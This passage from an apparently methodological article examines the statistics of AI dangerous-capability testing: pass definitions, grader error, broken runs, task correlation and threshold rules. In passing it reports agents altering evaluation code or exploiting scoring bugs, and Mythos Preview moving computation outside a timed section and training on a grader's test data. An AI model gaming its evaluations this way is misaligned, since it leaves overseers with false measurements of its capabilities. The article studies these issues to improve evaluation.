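Some faults affect certain batteries much more than others. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in which researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that they had been underestimating models because of refusals. Sometimes the model ended the evaluation abruptly, and sometimes it stopped engaging with the task. The software around the model can also be at fault. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a major bug in one benchmark's scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools, and excludes that scaffold from its analysis.

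Suppose that with probability f the run is faulty and every task fails, and that otherwise the tasks are independent. A dangerous model then goes unflagged with probability

$$f + (1-f)\,P(\text{miss in a sound run}).$$

With f = 0.1, the miss rate of the five-of-ten rule for the dangerous model at 0.7 rises from 4.7% to 14.3%. The false-alarm rate for the harmless model at 0.3 falls slightly, from 15.0% to 13.5%, because a broken run can't flag any model. Neither a longer battery nor a lower cut gets the miss rate below 10%, because even a one-of-ten rule misses the dangerous model whenever the run breaks.

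Whole-run failure also shows why a single correlation isn't enough to determine error rates. Counting the broken runs, the dangerous model passes each task 63% of the time, and the correlation between tasks is 0.19, close to the value in the earlier examples. But a beta-binomial model with the same pass rate and correlation gives a miss rate of 24.9%, compared with 14.3% under whole-run failure. The rates differ because mediocre batteries are common under the beta-binomial model and many scores fall just short of the cut, whereas under whole-run failure scores are either zero or what they would be without the failure. Someone who estimated ρ from results that included a few broken runs and then applied the beta-binomial formulas would get the wrong miss rate and probably look for the wrong remedy.

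This pattern makes the fault easy to spot in a strong model. A model with a success probability of 0.7 fails all ten tasks in only about six sound runs per million, so a zero almost certainly means that the run was faulty. By contrast, a weak model with a success probability of 0.05 scores zero in 60% of sound runs. If one run in ten is faulty, a zero from that model means a faulty run only about 16% of the time. The testers don't know beforehand which kind of model they have, so they need to read the record of the run.

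Testers reading the record have to separate faults in the setup from mistakes by the model. The checking instructions in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) always treat a tool that the system prompt promises but the environment lacks as a violation, even if the model completes the task anyway. If the model instead calls a different interface from the one specified and gets an error, that may be misuse, which doesn't count as a failure of access. The distinction affects the count because misuse, unlike a missing tool, is evidence about ability. Testers also have to decide what to do with tasks that never ran properly. According to Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard*, infrastructure problems meant that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a software benchmark when it evaluated two of its models. Leaving such tasks out shortens the battery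 a little, whereas scoring them as failures would make the test more likely to miss a capable model.

Faults can also inflate a score. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites cases in which agents altered the evaluation code to report success or exploited bugs in the scoring. If a harmless model had a 10% chance of passing every task in this way, the false-alarm rate of the five-of-ten rule would rise from 15.0% to 23.5%. Such a false alarm usually prompts an investigation, which may well uncover the fault. A broken run that produces a low score is more dangerous because the result is reassuring and nobody has a reason to check it.

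Running the whole battery a second time helps if the faults are accidental. If each run has an independent 10% chance of breaking, both break only 1% of the time. A second run doesn't help if a tool is missing every time or the model refuses consistently, and it doesn't reduce local dependence. Broken runs and local dependence can also occur together. With a 10% chance of a broken run and a task correlation of 0.2 in the unbroken runs, the five-of-ten rule misses the dangerous model 25.4% of the time, more than five times the rate for independent tasks.

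## Uncertainty about whether a single task is passed

Counting passed tasks requires a rule for what counts as passing one, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking workflows, one model attempted each of 25 tasks eight times. It passed 6 tasks every time, failed 8 every time, and had mixed results on the other 11. If a task counts as passed only when every attempt succeeds, the model passed 6 tasks. If one success is enough, it passed 17. The model would therefore meet a threshold of half the tasks under the second rule but not the first.

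### Definitions of a pass

Suppose a model passes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the testers make r independent attempts. Most definitions require at least m successes, which amounts to a small counting rule inside each task:

$$P(\text{task counts as passed}) = \sum_{j=m}^{r}\binom{r}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{r-j}.$$

With a single attempt, the probability of passing the task is p. If any success is enough, m is 1 and the probability is 1 − (1−p)^r, which researchers call pass@r. If every attempt must succeed, it is p^r. If the model must succeed on a set share s of attempts, m is sr rounded up. Instead of marking each task pass or fail, testers can credit it with the share of attempts that succeeded. The expected credit is then p, with variance p(1−p)/r.

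All but the strictest of these definitions appear in dangerous-capability testing. In the Opus 4 system card alone, Anthropic used at least one success in 30 attempts for cybersecurity challenges, an average over ten runs for software problems, and success in 20% of trials for data cleaning. In *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, the security company Irregular recommends running every test several times and finding the difficulty at which the success rate falls to a preset level, such as 10%.

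The table compares the definitions for the five-of-ten rule, with five attempts per task except in the first row. The harmless model still succeeds on 30% of attempts and the dangerous one on 70%, but each task now has its own p, drawn independently from a beta distribution whose spread gives two attempts at the same task a correlation of 0.5. The harmless model then fails all five attempts on 47% of tasks and passes all five on 11%, a slightly less extreme split than in *Bank-World*.

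| Definition of a pass | Expected passes, harmless | Expected passes, dangerous | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 3.0 | 7.0 | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| Any of five | 5.3 | 8.9 | 70.4% | under 0.1% |
| At least three of five | 2.8 | 7.2 | 12.0% | 3.5% |
| All five | 1.1 | 4.7 | 0.2% | 46.4% |
| Average over five | 3.0 | 7.0 | about 5% | about 4% |

A 20% share of five attempts is one success, so that definition gives the same results as "any of five". The 70% false-alarm rate for "any of five" is a reason to raise the cut rather than reject the definition. With the cut at eight of ten, the rates are 8.3% and 8.1%. Averaging does best here because it preserves the difference between a task the model passed once and one it passed four times.

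The definition can change real scores just as much. On one part of *FATE* (2025), a benchmark of formal algebra proofs, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 11.6% of problems with one attempt and 45.3% with at least one success in 64. If it had had an 11.6% chance on every problem, 64 attempts would have solved practically all of them, so it must have had almost no chance of solving more than half the problems. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the general formula for the expected share of tasks solved at least once in r attempts, which is the average of 1 − (1−p)^r over the tasks, where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. It also shows that the unsolved share can shrink quite slowly with more attempts when a battery contains many very hard tasks.

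### The data-deduplication test

The data-cleaning test in the Opus 4 card, with its 20% cutoff, shows how much uncertainty remains even after dozens of attempts. The agent had to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. A trial succeeded if the program's F1 score, which penalises both missed duplicates and wrongly removed lines, was at least 80%. The median scores were just short of 80%, at 76.2% for Opus 4 and 74.9% for Sonnet 4. If the required score had been 75%, at least half of Opus 4's trials would have succeeded.

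Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 trials and Sonnet 4 in 8 of 29. A Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with such a result. It includes every rate for which the observed share is within z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With observed share $\hat p$ and r trials, the ends are

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2r}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{r}+\dfrac{z^2}{4r^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{r}}.$$

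This gives 20.9% to 47.0% for Opus 4 and 14.7% to 45.7% for Sonnet 4. Only Opus 4's interval lies entirely above 20%, by 0.9 percentage points. The simpler textbook interval, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/r}$, would start at 19.1% for Opus 4, but it is less reliable with small samples. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% would do at least as well as Opus 4 in 3% of such tests, and at least as well as Sonnet 4 in 21%. Sonnet 4 would have needed about 107 trials at the same success rate for its interval to lie entirely above 20%.

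Anthropic counted both models as above the threshold. That was right for a test meant to rule out a capability, because the capability is ruled out only if the whole interval lies below the threshold. With 46 trials, this requires three successes or fewer, and with 29 it requires at most one. Ten trials are too few, because even ten failures leave an upper limit of 28%. Ruling out a 20% success rate this way takes at least 16 trials, all of them failures.

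### Which definition suits the threat

In the same card, the choice of definition roughly doubles the scores on one test. SecureBio, which created the ten-pathogen test, wrote "creative biology" questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, as a weak proxy for developing novel weapons. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average, but 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Sonnet 4 scored 0.37 and 0.74. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score about 0.10.

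Anthropic preferred the mean, reasoning that the answers are hard to verify and an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 was right. Someone who picks one of 30 answers at random does no better than someone who asks once. This argument holds only if the attacker has no way to check the answers. An attacker with a laboratory might test three candidates, which would raise the chance of success to 1 − (1−p)³. The right value of r is therefore the number of answers an attacker could test, which may be far below 30 but is not necessarily one.

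Using the mean also made the result easier to compare with earlier ones. Anthropic had no clear threshold for this test and treated a score similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's average of 0.41 as weak evidence against a dangerous jump in ability. The card gives no best-of-30 score for Sonnet 3.7.

In cybersecurity an attacker usually learns at once whether an exploit worked, so counting any success as a pass is easier to defend. Anthropic notes that web attacks are especially forgiving, because attackers can test them locally and failure has few consequences. In a live network, however, a failed intrusion may alert the defenders. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step takeover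 of one network in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The model passes this task if the requirement is any success or a 20% success rate, but fails if it is 50%. The Wilson interval for 3 successes in 10 attempts is 11% to 60%, so ten attempts can't settle whether the model meets the 50% requirement.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman argues more generally for allowing multiple attempts, because real users can often try several times or pick the best of several outputs. By his account, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then allowed multiple attempts and recalculated it as about 0.72. He also quotes an earlier Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed after one success in ten, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time "can likely be easily improved".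 This is a reason to count any success even when an attacker can't verify answers, since on this reasoning a rare success today predicts what the model will achieve with better prompting or a little more training. But the definition is very sensitive. With ten attempts, a task has even odds of counting as passed when the model's success rate per attempt is only 6.7%.

Anthropic was not entirely consistent on this point. For two long virology tasks in the Opus 4 card, it reported the best of five attempts on one and at least one success in five on the other. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first, above the 0.80 at which Anthropic would assume the capability was present, and 0.72 on the second. A novice would presumably also find a flawed laboratory protocol hard to spot, but the generous definition of a pass was at least cautious, since it makes missing a capability less likely.

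### Errors in grading

So far, a success has meant a real success. In practice a grader decides, and graders make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Correct answers make up a share p of the total, and incorrect ones make up 1−p, so the observed pass rate is

$$p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

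*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the judge's raw pass rate overstates low success rates and understates high ones. False passes and false fails cancel when the true success rate p equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity).

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) provides realistic values. An AI judge decided whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar, and humans checked 164 of the pairs. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. With those values, the errors cancel at a success rate of about 20%. The dangerous model's observed pass rate falls from 70% to 62%, and the miss rate of the five-of-ten rule, with one attempt per task, rises from 4.7% to 13.6%. The false-alarm rate falls slightly,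 to 12.4%. Under a one-of-ten rule, a model that can't do any of the tasks would be flagged 28% of the time, because the grader wrongly accepts 3.2% of failures.

Solving the formula for p gives a correction:

$$\hat p_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

The correction needs a fairly large sample of answers that humans have also graded. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, it takes about 200 such answers to estimate the true rate to within about five percentage points.

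The sample should also come from the model under test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had one AI judge grade two models' answers to biology questions. The correction has a denominator that is zero for a grader no better than chance and one for a perfect grader. It was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's, though on mathematics questions the two values were almost equal. The correction divides any mismatch between the assumed and actual error rates by this number, so a mismatch matters most when the grader is poor. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using a shared correction ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. A developer who measures a grader's error rates on last year's model and reuses them for a new one could make the same mistake.

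A longer battery averages out some grading noise, but not a fault that affects every task. If the grader's strictness shifts the whole battery's score by a random amount B, and n tasks each add independent noise with variance σ², the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(B) + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Only the second term shrinks as n grows. Suppose the judge's sensitivity for a given battery is equally likely to be 0.971 or 0.771. The dangerous model's pass rate then shifts up or down by 7 percentage points. With ten tasks, chance shifts the score by about 15 points, which hides the shift caused by the judge. With a thousand tasks, chance shifts the score by only 1.5 points, but the judge still shifts it by 7.

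### Faulty tasks and the best snapshot

Sometimes the task itself is faulty. Anthropic had doubts about the hand grading of the Deloitte questions, for example. It also found problems with six computational biology tests that the consulting firm Faculty.ai helped build for the Opus 4 assessment. The tests were meant to measure analysis of novel pathogens, but during the runs Anthropic found that models could score very highly on some of them by searching the literature or recalling published results. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic dropped these tests because of new concerns about how they specified the tasks and scored the answers. It also replaced the creative biology questions with an exercise in which experts probed the model, then rated how much it helped and how feasible the resulting plans were.

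Mythos Preview also cheated on two AI research tests. On one, it moved the computation outside the part of the program that the grader timed. On the other, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected trials and had people check the highest scores. It also found a bug that lowered scores by limiting models to a fifth of the text they could handle, so it reran the tests for an older model.

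Wrong answer keys are especially dangerous because they penalise the strongest models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this to find errors. They fitted a statistical model of ability to the answers of 114 AI models and looked for questions that stronger models were more likely to get "wrong". Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong keys. Some of the errors came from older benchmarks and were copied into later ones without checking. If wrong keys make two tasks in a ten-task battery impossible to pass, the five-of-ten rule misses the dangerous model 19.4% of the time instead of 4.7%. Land and Bikel's method needs results from many models, which developers are unlikely to have for a private battery of dangerous tasks.

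Developers also have to choose which version of the model to score. Anthropic tests several snapshots saved at different points in training, some of them without safety training. For Opus 4, it gave decision-makers every snapshot's scores, though the published system card mostly covers the final model. For Mythos Preview's automated biology tests, it published the highest score from any snapshot. The choice of snapshot can affect whether a model reaches a threshold. On a test that involved training a simulated four-legged robot, the final Sonnet 4 scored at most 0.35 against a threshold of 1, while an earlier snapshot scored right at the threshold.

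Taking the best snapshot makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely. If three equally capable snapshots each take the ten-task battery and their results are independent, the chance of flagging the harmless model at least once is 38.6%, up from 15.0% with one snapshot. The chance that all three miss the dangerous model is about one in ten thousand. Real snapshots face the same tasks and the same grader, so both effects are smaller in practice. The highest scores on different tests may also come from different snapshots, in which case the reported profile doesn't describe any single model.

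Results from one model snapshot also don't cover later versions. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview took over the simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10. Anthropic gave the newer version to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. On the first network, the improvement from the earlier version's 3 successes to the newer version's 6 could easily be luck, but it would change a fail to a pass under a rule that requires half the attempts to succeed.

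### The combined effect on ten tasks

The next table adds these sources of uncertainty to the five-of-ten rule. It uses the tasks of mixed difficulty from the earlier table and the AI judge's measured error rates. Each row after the first keeps everything in the row above and adds or changes one thing.

| Assumption added | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per task, perfect grader | 15.0% | 4.7% |
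| A pass requires three of five attempts | 12.0% | 3.5% |
| Grader errs independently on each attempt | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| Grader's strictness varies between batteries | 8.4% | 10.2% |
| One run in ten is broken and every attempt fails | 7.5% | 19.2% |

The extra attempts reduce both error rates, but grader errors and broken runs add more misses than the extra attempts remove. The final miss rate is four times the rate for a single attempt with a perfect grader, while the false-alarm rate is half its original level. Misses, which matter more than false alarms, therefore make up a larger share of the errors.

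Variation in the grader's strictness becomes the main problem in a longer battery, though it looks minor here. With 40 tasks, a cut at 20 and no broken runs, the miss rate is about 0.8% if the grader errs independently on each task and about 4% if its strictness varies from battery to battery. The calculation is still optimistic because it assumes that the grader and the broken runs are the only sources of local dependence.

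### More tasks or more attempts

A developer with a fixed budget can write more tasks or repeat the existing ones. Let $V_b$ be the variance of p between tasks and $V_w$ the average of p(1−p), the luck within a task. With n tasks and r attempts at each, the average score has variance

$$\frac{V_b + V_w/r}{n}.$$

With a total budget of T = nr attempts, this equals $(rV_b + V_w)/T$, which is smallest when r is 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different measurement, recommending one response per prompt and as many independent prompts as possible. For the five-of-ten rule, averaging five attempts at each of ten tasks gives error rates of about 5% and 4%. One attempt at each of fifty independent tasks, with the cut at 25, gives 0.2% and 0.1%.

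*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates how the benefit of repeating questions diminishes. If success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts at each question reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds. Each doubling of the number of questions halves the variance. The paper also warns that treating repeated answers as separate questions would make the error bars too narrow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) confirms the pattern on a large set of exam questions. Running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget first on more questions and then on varied prompts.

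These results assume that a new task costs nothing beyond the attempt itself. That is roughly true for a question drawn from a large existing pool, but not for a simulated company network that takes weeks to build. If creating a task costs $C$ times as much as one attempt, the best number of attempts per task is

$$r = \sqrt{C\,\frac{V_w}{V_b}}.$$

In the mixed battery above, $V_w$ and $V_b$ are equal, so the developer should make five attempts at each task if a new task costs as much as 25 attempts, and ten if it costs as much as 100.

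A developer also needs repeated attempts to apply a set-share definition or to estimate what an attacker with several tries could achieve. Jo and Wilson recommend at least three differently worded versions of each question, to show how much the phrasing matters. They don't recommend repeating identical wording just to reduce noise, and they consider the number of questions the biggest influence on precision. The 46 trials of the deduplication task measured Opus 4's ability on that task fairly well, but they couldn't show how the model would do on another task of the same kind.

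## How strongly the tasks in AI tests are correlated

A task correlation of 0.2 more than triples the miss rate of the five-of-ten rule, so the size of the correlation in real tests matters. The published values mentioned earlier range from near zero to about 0.9, largely because researchers measured different things. Some compared whole benchmarks across many models, where the correlation mostly reflects shared ability. Others looked at single questions after removing the effect of ability, or at a single model's results on groups of related questions.

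### Shared ability

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks from a public leaderboard. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. One weighted combination of the scores, the first principal component, accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Psychologists call such a dominant component a general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, cites an earlier study in which a single factor explained 65.6% and the average correlation between tests was 0.73.

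Part of the general factor reflects release date, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date accounted for half of the variation in Zhu's leading factor. When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every benchmark's scores, that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024 on. Krakauer suggests that models are becoming more specialised, but warns that the last group contains only four models. With four models and four unrelated benchmarks, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance by chance.

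These figures can't be used as ρ, because they come from comparing models of different ability. They are also correlations between averages over many questions, which are much stronger than correlations between single questions. In the earlier mix of harmless models with a success rate of 0.3 and dangerous ones with a success rate of 0.7, any two tasks have a correlation of 0.16. Scores on two benchmarks of 100 such tasks each would have a correlation of 0.95, even with no local dependence. A developer who used Zhu's 0.79 as ρ would conclude that ten tasks provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

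What counts as local dependence also depends on how "ability" is defined. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark slightly better than one general factor did, so models of equal general ability still differ in particular skills. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports correlations between whole benchmarks that remain after fitting a common factor. One is between a mathematics test and a test of following instructions, perhaps because both require handling technical notation. According to *AI Cartography* (2026), if models differ in a trait that the analysis leaves out, and two questions depend on it with strengths b₁ and b₂, the trait adds b₁b₂σ² to the covariance of the answers, where σ² is the trait's variance across models. This covariance is what the testers want to measure if the trait is knowledge of virology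 and the battery is about virology, but it is noise if the trait is familiarity with one software library that several tasks happen to use.

### Yen's Q3

The standard check for local dependence in exams is a statistic called Q3, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. The analyst first fits a model that gives every question a difficulty and every test-taker an ability, and therefore predicts the probability $P_i(\hat\theta_m)$ that test-taker m answers question i correctly. The residual is the actual result, 1 or 0, minus that prediction. Q3 is the correlation between the residuals on two questions across all the test-takers:

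$$d_{im} = Y_{im} - P_i(\hat\theta_m), \qquad Q_{3,ij} = \operatorname{corr}_m(d_{im}, d_{jm}).$$

If models that do unexpectedly well on one question also do unexpectedly well on another, Q3 for that pair is positive.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* reports Q3 for five large benchmarks, using answers from roughly 3,500 to 4,700 models on each. The average over all pairs of questions ranged from 0.002 to 0.011 across the benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, 1.0% of pairs had a value above 0.20 after adjusting for the test's average. This share ranged from 0.2% on a set of mathematics problems to 2.1% on a test of truthfulness. The study attributes these pairs to shared templates or topics and concludes that local independence holds reasonably well.

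That is good evidence about questions picked at random from a large pool, but it is less reassuring for a battery. Suppose the 5,600 HellaSwag questions in the study fell into 100 groups of 56, with a correlation of 0.2 inside each group and none between groups. Only 1% of pairs would be correlated, and the average correlation over all pairs would be 0.002. Yet the design effect would be 12, so the whole set would be equivalent to only about 470 independent questions. Ten questions drawn at random would be practically independent, but ten from the same group would be equivalent to only 3.6 independent ones.

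Q3 also cannot detect dependence that shifts all of a model's results together. The ability estimate comes from the same answers as the residuals, so any such shift ends up in the estimate. If a badly chosen system prompt lowers one model's score on every question, the model's estimated ability falls and the residuals look normal. An average Q3 near zero is therefore very weak evidence against faults that affect a whole battery.

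### Groups of similar prompts

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, is much less reassuring. It estimates that standard methods overstate the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The study used four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool for probing the security of language models, and ran each prompt 25 times on two small models with 2.8 billion parameters. Its method groups prompts with similar wording and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success probability. It treats the number of groups as unknown and favours numbers that fit the results well. The effective number of prompts is the number of groups.

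Treating a group as a single observation assumes that the correlation inside it is 1. If the average group has 5.6 prompts but the correlation is only 0.2, counting every prompt as independent overstates the effective sample size by a factor of 1.9, compared with 5.6 if the correlation were 1. Tests also differ in how similar their tasks are. Attack prompts are often variations on one known weakness, which makes them closer to copies of each other than exam questions are.

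Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar results, either. Llewellyn and colleagues also measured how much the prompts in other benchmarks cluster, on a scale where 0.5 means random scatter and values near 1 mean strong clustering. HellaSwag scored 0.72, although its Q3 values are mostly close to zero. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Lost in Benchmarks?*. They trained a neural network to predict which questions a model would answer correctly, and its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.1% when they identified each question by a numerical summary of its text instead of a unique label. They argue that questions with similar text need not behave similarly as measurements. The drop is small and could have other causes, but it is consistent with the HellaSwag result.

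Most pairs of questions in a big benchmark are nearly independent after accounting for the model's ability and the questions' difficulty. But when a set of attacks is built around a few weaknesses, many of the prompts test the same weakness, so the set contains far fewer distinct tests than prompts. A set of dangerous-capability tests could resemble either, depending on how its designers wrote the tasks.

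The Turing Institute's correction is suitable for estimating how vulnerable a model is to the particular attacks in a test set, but not to new ones, which further limits its use for setting thresholds. On one attack set, the usual 95% interval for a model's success rate ran from 0.22 to 0.40, and the corrected interval ran from 0.24 to 0.28. The corrected interval is narrower, even though the method finds fewer independent prompts, because it includes uncertainty about the groups in the set but not about which other groups the designers might have written.

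### Correlation in one model's results

An earlier proposal works with a single model's scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, a correction from the social sciences for questions that come in known groups. With $s_{ic}$ for the score on question i in group c, and $\bar s$ for the average score over all n questions, it is

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}(s_{ic}-\bar s)(s_{jc}-\bar s).$$

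The first term is the ordinary squared standard error. The sum adds the products of the deviations for every pair of questions in the same group. These products are mostly positive if a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together.

The paper gives the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Squaring this ratio gives the design effect, which gives the correlation within groups if the groups are of equal size.

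| Benchmark | Questions per group | Ratio of standard errors | Implied ρ within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (exam passages) | 3.3 | 1.10 | 0.09 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 10 | 1.88 | 0.28 |
| DROP (reading passages) | 16.4 | 3.05 | 0.54 |

The implied values for the reading tests are somewhat too high because the groups in those tests vary in size. Even allowing for this, the implied values are far above the typical Q3, partly because they include shared difficulty. A maths problem that is hard in English is probably hard in Swahili too, so a model's results on the two versions agree. Q3 excludes this effect because the fitted statistical model already gives each question its own difficulty.

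Shared difficulty affects the result of a k-of-n rule. If the designers happen to build an unusually hard network, every task on it is hard, and a capable model falls short of the cut. Developers can correct for this part of the correlation by running older models on the battery to learn how hard its tasks are, then adjusting the cut. They can't adjust in advance for a new model's particular strength or weakness on that network.

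Clustered standard errors are reliable only with many groups. Suppose ten tasks form two groups of five, and a model passes six tasks. If it passes five in one group and one in the other, the clustered standard error is 29 percentage points, compared with 16 for the ordinary one. If it passes three in each, the correction for clustering is negative and the clustered standard error is only 5 points. An even split between two groups is only weak evidence that the groups don't matter, too weak to justify such a small standard error.

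The clustered correction also failed in Bowyer and colleagues' small simulated tests. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results for each rate with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They tried intervals with nominal levels from 80% to 99.5%.

Intervals that ignore the groups fail more often as the correlation within groups rises. For two groups of five tasks, the normal approximation implies that a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate about 86% of the time when ρ = 0.2 inside each group, and about 71% of the time when ρ = 0.6. The simulations by Bowyer and colleagues were closer to the second case, because the distribution they used for the spread between groups implies an average correlation of about 0.6. The simulations therefore show how badly the methods can fail when tasks within a group are more strongly correlated than they would be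 in most benchmarks.

The Bayesian calculation that worked at every sample size was a hierarchical model. It treats the groups' success rates as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution together with the overall rate. Its prior allows a broad range for the spread between groups, so equal scores in two groups don't reduce its estimate of the spread to zero. HiBayES, from the UK AI Security Institute (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), is another model of this type. According to Llewellyn and colleagues, both models require the analyst to know the groups beforehand. This is seldom a problem for a dangerous-capability battery, because its designers know which tasks share a network or a codebase.

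### Long agentic tasks

Reading passages are a poor guide to tasks that take a model hours of work with software tools. The best public data on such tasks comes from METR, which estimates how long a task models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed its results for 26 models on 228 tasks, which METR sorts into 79 families of related tasks. They model the difficulty of a task as

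$$\text{difficulty} = f(\log_2 \text{human time}) + \text{family effect} + \text{task effect}.$$

All tasks in a family share the same family effect, which makes their results correlated. The correlation is stronger when the variance of the family effect is larger compared with that of the task effect. Nguyen and Fithian allow both variances to change with the length of the task. Their family effect is the same for all models, so it captures shared difficulty but not one model's special familiarity with a family.

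METR itself uses a rule of thumb, giving a family of n tasks a total weight of √n. If the tasks were independent, the ideal weight would be n, and if they were identical, it would be 1. In between, the ideal weight is proportional to the effective number of tasks, which equals √n when

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt n + 1}.$$

METR's weighting is therefore about right if the correlation is 0.33 in a family of four tasks, 0.25 in a family of nine and 0.2 in a family of sixteen. The weighting is a convention rather than a measurement, but it shows how much correlation experienced testers consider it reasonable to allow for.

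Results on different tasks from the same pool should not agree more strongly than results from repeated runs of one task, which share a codebase, grader and difficulty. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous (all passes or all failures), compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the length of the task.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, derives how this correlation should change with task length. In Zhao's model, each task has a hidden difficulty that multiplies the risk of failure throughout the work. With one of Zhao's example curves and a constant risk per minute, the correlation between two runs is 0.46 for tasks the agent completes half the time, 0.34 for tasks one-eighth as long, and 0.54 for tasks eight times as long. These values come from the formula, not from a fit to the data. If the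 pattern holds, a single ρ is too simple for a battery that mixes short and long tasks, and the upper limit for different tasks of similar length is roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

### Estimating ρ from a small battery

Developers would prefer to measure ρ on their own battery, but ten tasks provide very little information about it. If all ten share one source of correlation, developers can't estimate ρ at all from a single model's results. Seven passes out of ten might come from a model with an ability of 0.7 on an ordinary battery, or from one with an ability of 0.5 on a battery that happens to suit it.

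Two groups of five tasks are enough to estimate the correlation within groups, but the estimate isn't useful. Suppose the true correlation is 0.2 and the model passes half of such tasks on average. In half of all cases, the numbers of tasks it passes in the two groups differ by at most one, and the standard estimate based on comparing variances is zero or negative, or can't be computed. In about one case in five, the estimate is 0.5 or higher. Repeating the runs doesn't solve this. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) explains that more trials improve the estimate of variation within a task, but a better estimate of variation between tasks requires more tasks.

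Testing more models helps if there are a great many. With five models, the standard error of a single Q3 value is about 0.5, so even a true correlation of 0.3 could not be distinguished from chance. With 3,500 models, the standard error is under 0.02. Q3 is also biased downward in short tests, again because ability is estimated from the same answers. With ten independent tasks, it averages about −0.11. Models are also not independent test-takers, so five from one company may provide little more information than one. When Land and Bikel assembled their panel of 114 models, they avoided pairs whose patterns of right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more, and the highest remaining correlation was still 0.78.

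Because benchmarks largely measure a shared general factor, a developer can estimate a model's ability from other tests and then check whether its results on the battery are consistently above or below what that ability predicts. This avoids the circularity in Q3, but it still can't show whether a consistent gap comes from a peculiarity of the battery or from a real skill that the other tests don't measure, such as knowledge of virology.

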